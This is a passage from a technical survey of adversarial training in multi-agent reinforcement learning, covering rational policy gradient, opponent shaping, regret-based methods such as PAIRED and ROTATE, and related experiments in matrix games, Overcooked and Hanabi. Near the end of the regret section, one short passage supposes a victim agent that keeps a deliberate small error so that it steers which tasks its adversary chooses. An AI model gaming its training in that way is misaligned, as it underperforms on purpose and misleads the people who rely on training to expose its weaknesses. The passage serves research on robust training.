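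Training can also stall when the adversary designs the environment instead of playing in it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) studies adversaries that choose the levels on which the victim falls furthest short of the best possible reward. Once the victim can no longer reduce that worst shortfall, the adversary keeps choosing the same levels, and the victim stops improving on the others. Beukman and colleagues also require the victim to act well across all levels. In their experiments, an algorithm based on this requirement continued learning after the usual method had stalled.

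### What the constraints cost

No constraint on the victim can raise the reward it can guarantee itself, because the best worst case among fewer policies is never higher. Some constraints leave that guarantee unchanged. In a finite two-player game where the victim can mix freely, every security policy (one that maximizes the guaranteed reward) is a best response to some adversary. If a security policy is weakly dominated, the victim can replace it with an undominated one that does at least as well against every adversary. So a victim that avoids strictly or weakly dominated policies can still guarantee itself the same reward, though it may give up gains from commitment.

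The loss comes from requiring the victim to believe that the adversary is self-interested. In the Safe/Risky game, rationalizability leaves only Risky, and the victim's guarantee falls from 0 to −10. Responding to the current adversary has the same effect if that adversary always helps. Playing Risky may still be worthwhile if the victim meets opponents at random and few of them are malicious. But attackers can choose their targets, so a victim known to play Risky may meet more malicious opponents than the designer expected.

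If a victim keeps learning after deployment, an adversary can also exploit it through what it learns. Durmann and Kleber describe earlier work on auctions in which a seller attracts a mean-based bidder with low prices and then raises them. The bidder's early gains keep its average reward high, so it continues to bid aggressively.

If the victim meets the same opponent repeatedly, it can avoid much of the loss by keeping more than one policy. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) describes a method that builds a finite set of non-dominated policies in training and adapts online after deployment. In the Safe/Risky game, the victim could play Risky until the adversary first punishes it, and Safe from then on. Over 100 rounds, the totals would be:

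| Victim | Adversary always helps | Adversary always punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Always Risky | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Always Safe | 100 | 0 |
| Risky until punished | 1,000 | −10 |

The adaptive victim's total never falls below −10, whatever the adversary does. This bound doesn't help if there is only one round, or if a single punishment is catastrophic.

### Which constraint each kind of training lacks

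The table below covers finite two-player games in which both players can play any mixed strategy. Every row except the last assumes that training has converged and that optimisation is exact.

| Game and adversary | Victim's update | Rationality obtained | Constraint still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, either adversary | ordinary or anticipating | security policy, which is also an equilibrium policy | caution; best responses in situations training never reached |
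| General-sum, minimising | ordinary or anticipating | security policy, so a best response to some adversary | rationalizability; caution, where several policies have the same worst case |
| General-sum, best-response | ordinary | equilibrium policy, so rationalizable | caution; best responses in situations training never reached |
| General-sum, best-response | anticipating | best policy to commit to, possibly strictly dominated | best response to some adversary, unless the opponent will observe the policy |
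| General-sum, minimising under the rationality constraint | ordinary | best response to a mixture of actions that each suit some victim | rationalizability, where those actions suit only a victim that nobody would train |
| Any game, training unfinished or cycling | ordinary or anticipating | none guaranteed | best response to some adversary |

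## Rational policy gradient, the algorithm and its results

The rationality constraint is easy to check in a small matrix game but hard to enforce on a neural network. To check whether an adversary's policy is a best response to some victim, a designer has to search through all possible victims and work out how much an adversary could earn against each, which is a reinforcement-learning problem. The usual small updates follow the direction that lowers the victim's reward fastest, which often leads out of the permitted set and, in the running game, leads towards column E. The designer could penalise irrationality, using something like the margin from the previous section, but would then have to solve a maximisation inside a minimisation after every update.

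Lauffer and colleagues avoid the search by choosing the hypothetical victim first and letting the adversary learn to respond to it, so whatever the adversary learns has a justification. They call the algorithm rational policy gradient (RPG).

### The manipulator

In RPG, the adversary trains in a separate copy of the game where another agent, the manipulator, takes the victim's place. If π_m is the manipulator's policy, the three agents have these objectives:

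- the adversary chooses π_a to maximise its own reward with the manipulator, U_a(π_m, π_a);
- the manipulator chooses π_m to minimise the real victim's reward, U_v(π_v, π_a);
- the victim chooses π_v to maximise that same reward, U_v(π_v, π_a).

The manipulator never plays against the victim, and its policy doesn't appear in the quantity it minimises, so it can affect the victim only through what the adversary learns. In the running game, for example, if the victim plays A, the manipulator plays B, so the adversary learns D. No manipulator could teach the adversary to play E.

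The designer discards the manipulator after training. The victim has no manipulator because its objective isn't adversarial. In methods that train several policies to be incompatible with each other, every objective is adversarial, so each policy gets its own manipulator.

### Shaping another player's learning

To train the manipulator, the designer needs to know how a change in its play would change what the adversary learns. Opponent shaping, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced under the name LOLA, provides this. Suppose one player, the shaper, has adjustable parameters x, and the other, an ordinary learner, has parameters y. The learner's next step will be

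Δy = η · ∂U_y/∂y,

where η is its step size. The shaper tries to maximise its reward after that step, U_x(x, y + Δy). To first order, its slope is

∂U_x/∂x + η · (∂U_x/∂y) · (∂²U_y/∂x∂y).

The first term is the ordinary update. In the second, the last factor measures how a change in x alters the learner's step, and ∂U_x/∂y measures how that step affects the shaper. The formula resembles the one for a victim that anticipates the adversary's best response, but it accounts for only one learning step.

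For a manipulator with parameters m and an adversary with parameters a, the first term is zero because the manipulator does not play in the game it cares about. The slope of the victim's reward is

η · (∂U_v/∂a) · (∂²U_a/∂m∂a),

and the manipulator moves in the opposite direction.

Foerster and colleagues used LOLA for self-interested players. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for pairs of ordinary learners. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA agents played the equilibrium 98.8% of the time, while ordinary learners never did.

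LOLA needs the other player's parameters, which a real opponent would not normally reveal. In a coin-collecting game, LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters chose coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, this fell to about 60%. RPG avoids this problem because the designer trains both the manipulator and the adversary. To attack a fixed victim, the designer only needs to be able to play against it.

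### The algorithm, line by line

The RPG update starts with the current parameters of the victim, the adversary and the manipulator. It has eight lines, four of which form a loop:

1. Copy the parameters of the victim and the adversary. The next few lines change only the copies.
2. Repeat lines 3 and 4 a chosen number of times, N.
3. Play episodes to collect data. The adversary's copy plays with the manipulator, and the victim's copy plays with the adversary's copy.
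4. Move each copy a small step towards more reward for itself.
5. End the loop.
6. Play the updated copies against each other to see how the victim would do after this learning.
7. Change the manipulator so as to lower the victim's reward in line 6, taking into account how the manipulator's play affected the steps in line 4.
8. Give the real victim and adversary one ordinary update each, with the adversary training against the new manipulator.

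Lines 2 to 5 are the lookahead, which tests the manipulator's influence on the copies before the real adversary learns anything. Line 8 uses no shaping, so the adversary still learns as any reward-maximising agent would.

Line 7 is hard to compute from sampled episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates a gradient by multiplying the rewards in an episode by the derivatives of the actions' log probabilities. This treats the episodes as fixed data, which is fine for one step of learning. But if the manipulator had played differently, the adversary's copy would have trained on different episodes and taken a different step. A program that differentiates through the step has to include that effect.

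RPG handles this with Loaded DiCE, an estimator that Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster published in 2019. It builds on an earlier estimator, DiCE, which multiplies each reward by a factor that always equals 1 but has a non-zero derivative. That derivative reflects how the probability of every action leading up to the reward depends on the parameters. The reward keeps its value, and software can differentiate the result as many times as necessary. Loaded DiCE uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected and vary less than raw rewards.

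### One update in the running game

Suppose the victim plays A with probability 0.8, the adversary plays C, D and E with equal probability, and the manipulator plays A with probability m = 0.5. The adversary's network gives each action a score, and each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. A learning step of size 1 changes each score by the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

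With the manipulator, C earns m, D earns 1 − m and E earns −1. The average is 0 for every m, so the lookahead step changes the scores by

C: m/3, D: (1 − m)/3, E: −1/3.

At m = 0.5, the adversary's copy now plays C and D with probability 0.38 each and E with probability 0.23. The victim's copy does not change, because C and D were equally likely when it took its step. The victim gets 0.15 against the adversary's updated copy.

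The manipulator then computes how this number changes with m. Raising m would move the adversary's copy from D towards C, which helps a victim that mostly plays A. The slope is 0.077, so with a step size of 4 the manipulator lowers m to 0.19. The real adversary then takes its step against the new manipulator.

| Adversary | C | D | E | Victim's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
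| Lookahead copy, m = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| After the real update, m = 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| One step of a minimising adversary instead | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.19 |

The victim's reward rises because the adversary is moving away from E, and the manipulator can only make that rise smaller. Against a minimising adversary, the reward falls because E becomes more likely. In the next update, D is more likely than C, so the RPG victim starts moving towards B, which makes it more robust.

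The manipulator's step in this example is four times the adversary's. Lauffer and colleagues found that the manipulator often needed a much larger learning rate than the adversary to have enough influence. Its rate was 80 times the adversary's in STORM, the coin-collecting grid world, but only half the adversary's in Hanabi, a card game.

### Partner-play regularisation

The adversary trains with the manipulator, but the manipulator's success depends on how the adversary does with the victim. The manipulator can therefore succeed by teaching the adversary too little. In a kitchen, for example, it could stay in one corner, so that the adversary never learns to cook around a moving partner. The adversary would then do badly with the victim out of inexperience, and the low score would not be evidence of a weakness in the victim.

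Lauffer and colleagues therefore add some episodes with the victim to the adversary's training. In these episodes, too, the adversary maximises its own reward. If they have weight ε, the adversary maximises

(1 − ε) · U_a(π_m, π_a) + ε · U_a(π_v, π_a).

In a matrix game, the adversary is still rational, because it is in effect responding to a single partner that plays like the victim with probability ε and like the manipulator otherwise.

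If ε is too large, the adversary never tests the victim. Suppose the victim in the running game always plays A and the manipulator always plays B. C then earns the adversary ε, and D earns 1 − ε. If ε is above 1/2, the adversary prefers C whatever the manipulator does, and it becomes a best-response adversary. Lauffer and colleagues used an ε of 0.15 in STORM, 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi, and none in matrix games. When training sets of policies, they found that values of 0.05 to 0.1 worked better for variety and 0.1 to 0.2 for robustness.

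Partner-play may also explain why RPG adversaries in STORM kept collecting coins, even though the constraint as written doesn't require it. In the running game with the extra row Quit, suppose the manipulator always quits and the victim plays A with probability a and B with probability b. With partner-play, the adversary gets εa from C, εb from D and −ε(a + b) from E, so E is no longer a best response unless the victim also always quits. Similarly, in STORM, an adversary whose manipulator has no coins can still earn something by matching the victim's coins.

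### Results in matrix games

With enough lookahead, RPG reached the even mixture of A and B in the running game. Ordinary learning tends to cycle around this mixture, as it does in matching pennies. A manipulator that looks several steps ahead can avoid the cycling by accounting for the victim's reaction. If the adversary plays D with probability 0.7, a victim that mixes evenly gets 0.5, as it does against any mixture of C and D. But if the victim then shifts to playing B with probability 0.6, it gets 0.54, so the manipulator would have done better to keep the adversary's mixture even. In an earlier draft, Lauffer and colleagues plotted runs with one to four lookahead steps, and more steps made learning steadier.

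In rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum, RPG cycled much as plain adversarial training did. Increasing the lookahead above about eight steps stopped the cycling and led the players to an even mixture. The constraint has no effect in a zero-sum game, so this benefit comes from opponent shaping.

Lauffer and colleagues also applied RPG to adversarial diversity. For two policies, the objective is the sum of their scores with themselves, minus λ times the sum of their scores with each other. In their experiments, λ was 0.25. The earlier draft uses this common-payoff game:

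| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The sensible pairs are A–C and B–F, which each earn 1 and get 0 if they swap partners, so the objective is 2. If the pairs are A–D and B–E, each earns 0.9 and swapping partners gives −1, so the objective is 1.8 + 2λ. The second set therefore scores higher under plain adversarial diversity whenever λ is above 0.1, even though D and E are strictly dominated. The RPG version, AD-RPG, finds the sensible pairs. In the mixed-motive game with two unequal ways to coordinate, AD-RPG finds both equilibria, whereas the plain method finds one and returns sabotage as its other solution.

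### Attacks and defences in the coin game

The main test of robustness used the version of STORM in which the players cannot see each other. Lauffer and colleagues attacked fixed victims with two kinds of constrained adversary. One, AP-RPG, minimises the victim's reward. The other maximises the victim's regret, measured by how much better another agent does with the same adversary. They also trained victims against each kind of adversary, using AT-RPG for the reward-minimising kind and PAIRED-RPG for the regret-maximising kind. PAIRED is PAIRED-RPG without the constraint.

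| Victim's training | Reward in training | Against the regret attack | Against the reward-minimising attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| AT-RPG | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Self-play and AD-RPG victims score very well in the last column but very poorly in the one before it. The reward-minimising attack therefore missed a serious weakness in both, so a score of 0.96 against it is weak evidence of robustness. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that this attack finds weaknesses inconsistently.

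The AT-RPG and PAIRED-RPG victims were much more robust to the regret attack, which is the best evidence that constrained training works. But their true worst cases are probably lower than the scores in the table. The AT-RPG victim scored 0.65 at the end of training, less than under either attack, so its training adversary seems to have been stronger than both.

The PAIRED-RPG scores are also surprisingly high. If players in STORM simply chose a colour without knowing their partner's choice, a victim that matched its training partner 93% of the time would have to favour one colour heavily, and a partner that collected the other colour would rarely match it. Such a partner would be rational, yet neither attack reduced the victim's score below 0.84. The victim may have found a better strategy, perhaps by noticing which coins have disappeared, or the attacks may have failed to find this partner.

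When players can see each other, AD-RPG policies are less brittle. In the original STORM, after about 10,000 episodes, the manipulators had led the two policies to collect different colours. When these policies were paired, each first collected its own colour, then responded to the mismatch by picking up a matching coin, which gave them some chance of a reward. They also avoided the penalty square that CoMeDi's policies went to on purpose.

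### Overcooked and Hanabi

In Overcooked, the published paper reports one success for the constrained attack, the anticlockwise cook that cut a self-play victim's reward from 240 to 4.6 in Cramped Room. According to the earlier draft, the attack found a weakness with only two of five random seeds, and the second successful seed cut the reward to 15.1. If each run has a 40% chance of success, five independent runs would all miss the weakness about 8% of the time. A designer who uses the attack as a test should therefore run it many times, and five seeds are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

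The same kitchen provides the clearest comparison between methods for producing varied policies. AD-RPG policies earned 240 with themselves and 240 with each other. Sabotage had reduced the score between different policies to 1.25 for plain adversarial diversity and 2 for CoMeDi. Lauffer and colleagues take the absence of incompatible AD-RPG policies to mean that this kitchen allows very few truly different strategies. The anticlockwise attack complicates that reading, since it is a different way of walking that a self-play cook could not handle. AD-RPG policies may have learned to cope with both directions.

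To measure robustness to unfamiliar partners, Lauffer and colleagues trained five runs each of AD-RPG, plain adversarial diversity and two versions of self-play. They paired all the policies with each other and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes per pair. The two self-play versions included an entropy bonus, a small reward for acting randomly, with a coefficient of 0.01 in one and 0.05 in the other.

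In a kitchen called Forced Coordination, one cook has to pick up onions that the other passes. Self-play cooks with the same entropy bonus often worked well together, but cooks with different bonuses were completely incompatible. An AD-RPG cook in the receiving role did almost perfectly with every partner, because it could adapt to different ways of passing onions. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where there are more ways to divide the work, AD-RPG policies from separate runs also did much better together than self-play policies.

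Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Lauffer and colleagues used small versions with three or four colours instead of five. According to their project page, AD-RPG matched or outperformed the other methods. Self-play with the larger entropy bonus also performed well, which surprised them because self-play agents in Hanabi usually develop private signals. They suggest that the small deck, or their policies' lack of memory, gave the agents less opportunity to develop such signals.

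*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) finds that the entropy coefficient greatly affects how well separately trained policies work together in Hanabi and Overcooked, and recommends trying far higher values than usual. The self-play baselines may therefore understate how well self-play with an even larger, well-tuned entropy bonus can do with partners trained the same way. This matters less for partners trained by other methods, since the high-entropy policies in Overcooked were compatible with each other but often earned almost no reward with other partners.

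The small number of runs is another weakness. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, point out that pairing every run with every other breaks the independence that confidence intervals assume. Five runs make ten pairs, and one bad run affects four of them. In one of their experiments, three of eight runs were noticeably weak, which would affect 18 of the 28 possible pairs. Averaging 1,000 episodes per pair doesn't fix this, because it reduces only the noise within a pair.

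Wolski and colleagues' results support using separate runs as stand-ins for agents that different people built. They trained 11 working implementations of one coordination method for a cooperative game called Yokai. Policies averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from another. They tested only one method in one game, so the finding may not carry over to RPG.

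It is also unclear how much of AD-RPG's success comes from the manipulators. Partner-play gives each policy direct practice with the other policy in its run, which could improve robustness by itself. None of the baselines trains two policies with partner-play but without manipulators, so the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

### Guarantees and cost

The constraint guarantees that the adversary is a best response to something, but RPG only moves the adversary towards a best response while the manipulator is also changing. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the adversary ends up rational. The earlier draft calls RPG only an approximate solution to the constrained problem.

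A designer can check a finished adversary in the same way as a victim, by freezing its partner (the manipulator) and training a new agent with that partner to see if it earns much more than the adversary. An adversary that fails this check might still be a best response to some other partner. In games with partner-play, the new agent should train with the same mix of manipulator and victim as the adversary did.

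RPG is also slow. Adversarial diversity takes about twice as long as the simpler methods because it trains twice as many agents, and AD-RPG takes about three times as long as adversarial diversity. The overhead grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents and does not otherwise depend on the size of the problem. Each experimental run took between a minute and 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

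The more serious technical problem is that estimates of how the manipulator affects the adversary's learning vary a great deal between samples, so training needs large batches of episodes. Foerster and colleagues had the same problem and avoided estimating third derivatives from samples. In the earlier draft, Lauffer and colleagues report that badly chosen settings could make the manipulator's policy collapse, after which it earned very little reward. They also avoided PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in each update, because those limits might interfere with the derivatives.

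Opponent shaping methods that need less computation might help. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which modifies the shaper's own advantages instead of differentiating through the other player's learning. The shaper favours actions that are good for the other player if the shaper has done well so far in the episode, and PPO can use the modified advantages directly. To use this in RPG, a designer would have to adapt the formula to a manipulator whose goal is to lower a third agent's reward.

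Opponent shaping can also influence much larger networks. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language models to shape other language models in three repeated matrix games, and the shapers exploited opponents that started with a range of policies. The shapers pursued their own reward, so the results do not show that a manipulator could train a language model to be a rational adversary.

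The evidence for RPG still comes from the group that developed it. Niklas Lauffer presented the method at a seminar in June 2026, and the abstract in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) contains the same claims as the original paper. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

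## Regret and other objectives that avoid useless adversaries

Rational policy gradient requires the designer to know the adversary's rewards. A designer who doesn't know them can still discourage pointless sabotage by having the adversary maximise the victim's regret, which depends only on the victim's rewards. Lauffer and colleagues combined regret with their constraint in PAIRED-RPG, which did well in STORM. Regret also works without the constraint.

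### Regret in the running game

The victim's regret is the best reward any policy could get against the adversary, minus the reward the victim gets:

R(π_v, π_a) = max over m of U_v(m, π_a) − U_v(π_v, π_a).

In the running game with the extra row W, the victim's regrets are:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **W** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Column E gives the victim −1 whatever it does, so its regret there is 0. A regret-maximising adversary therefore chooses C or D. If the victim plays A with probability p and B otherwise, its regret is 1 − p against C and p against D. The larger of these is lowest at p = 1/2, the same even mixture that the rationality constraint produces. W has a regret of 1 against both C and D, so a victim minimising regret has a reason to move away from it.

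Minimising regret does not remove every irrational threat. In the Safe/Risky game, Safe has a regret of 9 if the adversary helps, and Risky has a regret of 10 if the adversary punishes. Punish isn't useless as a test, because the victim could have avoided the loss by playing Safe. The victim minimises its maximum regret by playing Risky 9/19 of the time (about 47%). Against a self-interested adversary, this earns the victim about 5.3 on average, compared with 10 if it always played Risky.

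### PAIRED

In 1951, Leonard Savage proposed minimising maximum regret as a rule for decisions under uncertainty. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues turned this rule into a training method, PAIRED, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Their adversary designs environments, such as mazes, instead of playing in them.

Computing regret exactly would require the best possible policy for each environment. PAIRED estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same environments as the victim (the "protagonist" in PAIRED). The training loop has three steps:

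1. The adversary builds an environment.
2. The victim and the antagonist each play several episodes in it, separately.
3. The adversary and the antagonist update to increase the antagonist's lead over the victim, and the victim updates to reduce it.

An impossible maze earns the adversary nothing because both agents fail. If agents also get more reward for finishing quickly, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the victim can't. As the victim improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

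Dennis and colleagues prove that the victim minimises its maximum regret if the three policies are in Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist are jointly a best response to the victim, meaning that they could not gain even by changing their policies together. The proof treats the adversary and antagonist as a single player in a zero-sum game against the victim, with regret as the payoff. An equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game is always a security policy, which in this game is one that minimises the maximum regret.

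The running game shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the victim and the antagonist both play A and the adversary plays C. Both agents get 1, so the estimated regret is 0. The antagonist would lose by switching to B alone, and the adversary would gain nothing by switching to D alone, because the antagonist would then fail too. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the victim's true maximum regret is 1. The estimate would reveal that regret only if the adversary switched to D and the antagonist switched to B at the same time.

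Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the victim does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. The victim could always copy the antagonist, so at equilibrium the antagonist can't do better in the current environment. It also can't do better in any other environment, because the adversary would then switch to that one. The guarantee is therefore weak if the antagonist performs poorly.

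In the maze experiments, the adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with a minimising adversary and with random placement, then tested the victims on human-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED victims reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for victims of the minimising adversary and none for victims of random placement. In another, PAIRED victims succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did. Each method had only five training runs, with ten trials each.

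Another experiment used a one-legged hopping robot, with an adversary that applied extra forces to its joints. Once the minimising adversary reached full strength, it made the task impossible and the victim's reward fell to zero. The PAIRED adversary had to leave the antagonist able to hop, so the task remained solvable.

Regret can also leave the adversary with nothing to learn from. If neither agent can solve any mazes, every maze has an estimated regret of 0. Dennis and colleagues tried an adversary that filled the grid square by square and could place any number of walls. Victims then solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 in the main version. They suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes.

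The estimate can also be too high. PAIRED subtracts the victim's average reward from the reward of the antagonist's best episode, which reduces noise but favours the antagonist. If both agents have the same policy and succeed half the time by luck, the antagonist's best episode will usually be a success, so the adversary is rewarded for a weakness that may not exist.

### Rewards that regret ignores

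Minimising adversaries can be misled by parts of the victim's reward that the victim cannot influence. Regret ignores them. Suppose the designer adds h(b) to the victim's reward whenever the adversary plays b, and let H(π_a) be the average of h under the adversary's policy. H does not depend on the victim's policy, so the new regret is

R′(π_v, π_a) = max over m of [U_v(m, π_a) + H(π_a)] − [U_v(π_v, π_a) + H(π_a)] = R(π_v, π_a).

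The added amount raises the best possible reward and the victim's actual reward equally, so it cancels out of the regret. Neither the adversary's choice nor the victim's minimax-regret policy changes.

An example is matching pennies with a penalty of 3 when the adversary plays R. If the victim plays L with probability p, the regrets are as follows.

| | L, either game | R, no penalty | R, with penalty |
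|---|---|---|---|
| **Best possible reward** | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| **Victim's reward** | 2p − 1 | 1 − 2p | −2p − 2 |
| **Regret** | 2 − 2p | 2p | 2p |

The maximum regret is lowest at p = 1/2, where it is 1, with or without the penalty. Once there is a penalty, a victim trained against a minimising adversary learns to always play R, which has a regret of 2 against L.

As with best responses, this holds only if the victim cannot influence the added amount. A fixed penalty for entering a finished maze cancels out, but a penalty that depends on the adversary's reactions during the episode does not.

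A policy that minimises maximum regret is also a security policy in an adjusted game, where the designer subtracts the victim's best reward in each column from all the victim's rewards in that column. This does not change the victim's best responses, so a minimax-regret policy in a finite two-player game is never strictly dominated.

But minimizing maximum regret can produce the wrong policy in a zero-sum game. Suppose the adversary receives the 3 that the victim loses when the adversary plays R. The game is then zero-sum, and R is the adversary's better action whatever the victim does. The victim should always play R and get −2, but the minimax-regret policy is still the even mixture, which gets −3. Lauffer and colleagues' constraint would avoid this problem because it leaves the adversary's solutions in zero-sum games unchanged.

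In rock-paper-scissors, regret and reward minimisation lead to the same victim policy. For each adversary action, the victim has an action that beats it, so the victim's best possible reward is the same in every column of the payoff matrix.

### Weighting difficulty against solvability

A designer can also combine the two objectives. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, the adversary maximises

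α · [−U_v(π_v, π_a)] + (1 − α) · V*(π_a),

where V*(π_a) is the highest reward that any victim could get against π_a. At α = 1 this is a minimising adversary. At α = 1/2 it maximises regret, and at α = 0 it looks for the easiest environment, regardless of how the victim does.

The adversary's choice depends heavily on the weight α. If the victim in the running game mixes A and B evenly, C and D are each worth 1 − 1.5α to the adversary and E is worth 2α − 1, so the adversary prefers E when α exceeds 4/7 (about 0.57). Adding h(b) to the victim's reward changes the adversary's objective by (1 − 2α)h(b), which disappears only at α = 1/2.

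The range of useful weights was similarly narrow in an experiment with a simulated lunar lander, where the adversary delayed the lander's commands by up to ten steps. Victims trained with α at 0.4 or 0.5 coped well with delays, but those trained with α = 0 were not robust, and those trained at 0.6 and 1 were too cautious. A procedure that adjusted α during training did about as well as the best fixed values.

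In a second experiment, the victim had to merge onto a motorway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. The minimising adversary learned to block the lane, and its victim learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. With α = 1/2, the victim learned to merge and then move immediately into the far lane, away from the other car.

The victim in this method anticipates the adversary's response. In theory, it therefore gets at least its Nash payoff, as it would in a non-degenerate matrix game, provided the adversary's best response is always unique. But the algorithm is only guaranteed to converge locally, and its table of second derivatives grows with the square of the number of network parameters. The algorithm also needs an extra agent to estimate V*, and that agent may get stuck at a poor policy.

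A victim that anticipates the adversary's choice can also gain by keeping a weakness, because it still maximises reward and does not minimise regret. Suppose it has mastered two mazes, one worth 10 and the other worth 2. Its regret is 0 in both, so the adversary might choose either. By making a tiny deliberate error in the first maze, the victim could raise its regret there and ensure that the adversary always chooses that maze. The victim loses little reward through the error in this example, but training would reinforce it.

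### Co-players that treat the two agents differently

The PAIRED adversary has to give the victim and the antagonist the same maze. But an adversary that plays alongside them can help the antagonist and sabotage the victim, which produces large regret without revealing anything useful about the victim.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a five-round game in which both players share a reward. In each round, each player chooses H or T, and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Either player can instead choose S (sabotage), which gives both −1 and ends the game.

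Suppose an adversary plays H until its partner plays T, then plays S. A partner that always plays H gets 5 in total. A victim that starts with T gets 0 in the first round and −1 in the second, so its regret is 6. If the adversary always played H, the same victim could switch to H after the first round and get 4 in total, for a regret of 1. Sabotage therefore increases regret, even though it prevents the victim from showing that it can adapt.

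This adversary also satisfies Lauffer and colleagues' constraint. With a partner that always plays H, it gets 5, the highest reward in the game, so it is a best response to that partner. It sabotages only in situations that this partner never reaches. The stricter version would exclude it, because a partner that gives every action positive probability would sometimes play T, and ending the game then would reduce the reward.

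Wang and colleagues trained adversaries to maximise regret from the start of this game and then examined all 341 possible situations before the game ends. In more than a third of them, the adversary was almost certain to choose sabotage. It had learned to punish its partner for departing from the agreed sequence, so the victim rarely received a positive reward to learn from.

### Competence in every situation

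ROTATE, the method Wang and colleagues propose, also measures regret starting from situations in the middle of an episode. Half of these starting points come from episodes between the adversary and the victim, and half from episodes between the adversary and the partner that suits it best.

Suppose the adversary has played H and the victim T, with four rounds left. If the adversary sabotages, even the best possible partner gets −1 from this point, so the victim's regret is 0. If the adversary keeps playing H, the best partner gets 4 and a victim that keeps playing T gets 0, so the regret is 4. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore does better by continuing to play H, which would benefit a partner who knew how to respond.

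ROTATE also gives the adversary a bonus for the reward it can achieve with its best partner. Consider first a version that measures only from the start of the episode. Let B be the reward with the best partner, V the reward with the victim and λ the weight of the bonus. The adversary then maximises

B − V + λB.

Let M be the highest reward any pair can get and L the lowest reward an adversary can inflict on the victim. An adversary from the best possible pair would score at least λM, because its B is M and its V is at most M. The adversary that maximises the objective must score at least as much, and its V is at least L. Therefore

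(1 + λ)B ≥ λM + L.

In the five-round game, M is 5 and L is −1, so λ = 1 guarantees that the adversary can achieve at least 2 with some partner. This bound does not prevent sabotage, because the adversary that punishes T already achieves 5 with a partner that always plays H. Wang and colleagues therefore prove a similar bound for the situations that come up in training, with either partner. With this objective, the trained adversary almost never sabotaged in any of the 341 situations. But the bound is on an average over situations, so it would still allow sabotage in rare ones.

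Neither this requirement nor the rationality constraint implies the other. A slow but reliable cook may be competent in every situation without being a best response to anyone, because a faster cook would get a higher reward.

ROTATE trains a new adversary in each round and keeps all the earlier ones, so that the victim does not forget how to work with them. Wang and colleagues tested it in five Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners for each task. It had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. In the other, a kitchen where both cooks have everything they need to work alone, a minimising adversary produced the best victim. PAIRED did comparatively badly, and CoMeDi was the strongest of the existing methods. The comparison did not include rational policy gradient.

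The weight of the competence bonus needs tuning. In Counter Circuit, one of the kitchens, victims trained with intermediate weights did best with unfamiliar partners, while in the foraging game larger weights were better. Training also takes a lot of computation, since every round trains a new adversary and a new best partner from scratch. The theory covers only the adversary's competence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why competent adversaries should produce better victims.

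### Searching among plausible partners

Another approach is to restrict the adversary to partners that resemble existing ones. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) do this with GOAT, the method they present in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*. They first train a generative model to imitate pairs of agents from a varied population. The model turns a list of numbers into a partner's behaviour. They then freeze the model and train an adversary to find the numbers that maximise the victim's regret.

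The adversary cannot add new forms of sabotage to the model, but the model may already be able to produce useless partners. When Chaudhary and colleagues had the adversary minimise the victim's reward instead of maximising its regret, it concentrated on one small region of the model, where one of the partners it found stood still in a corner. With the regret objective, the adversary moved between regions as the victim improved, and the resulting victim did better.

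They also tested GOAT with 40 people, each of whom played one round of Overcooked with each of six kinds of agent. In a kitchen where players could make soup from onions or tomatoes, GOAT scored 38% more than the best earlier method. In Counter Circuit the two methods' scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the highest possible score.

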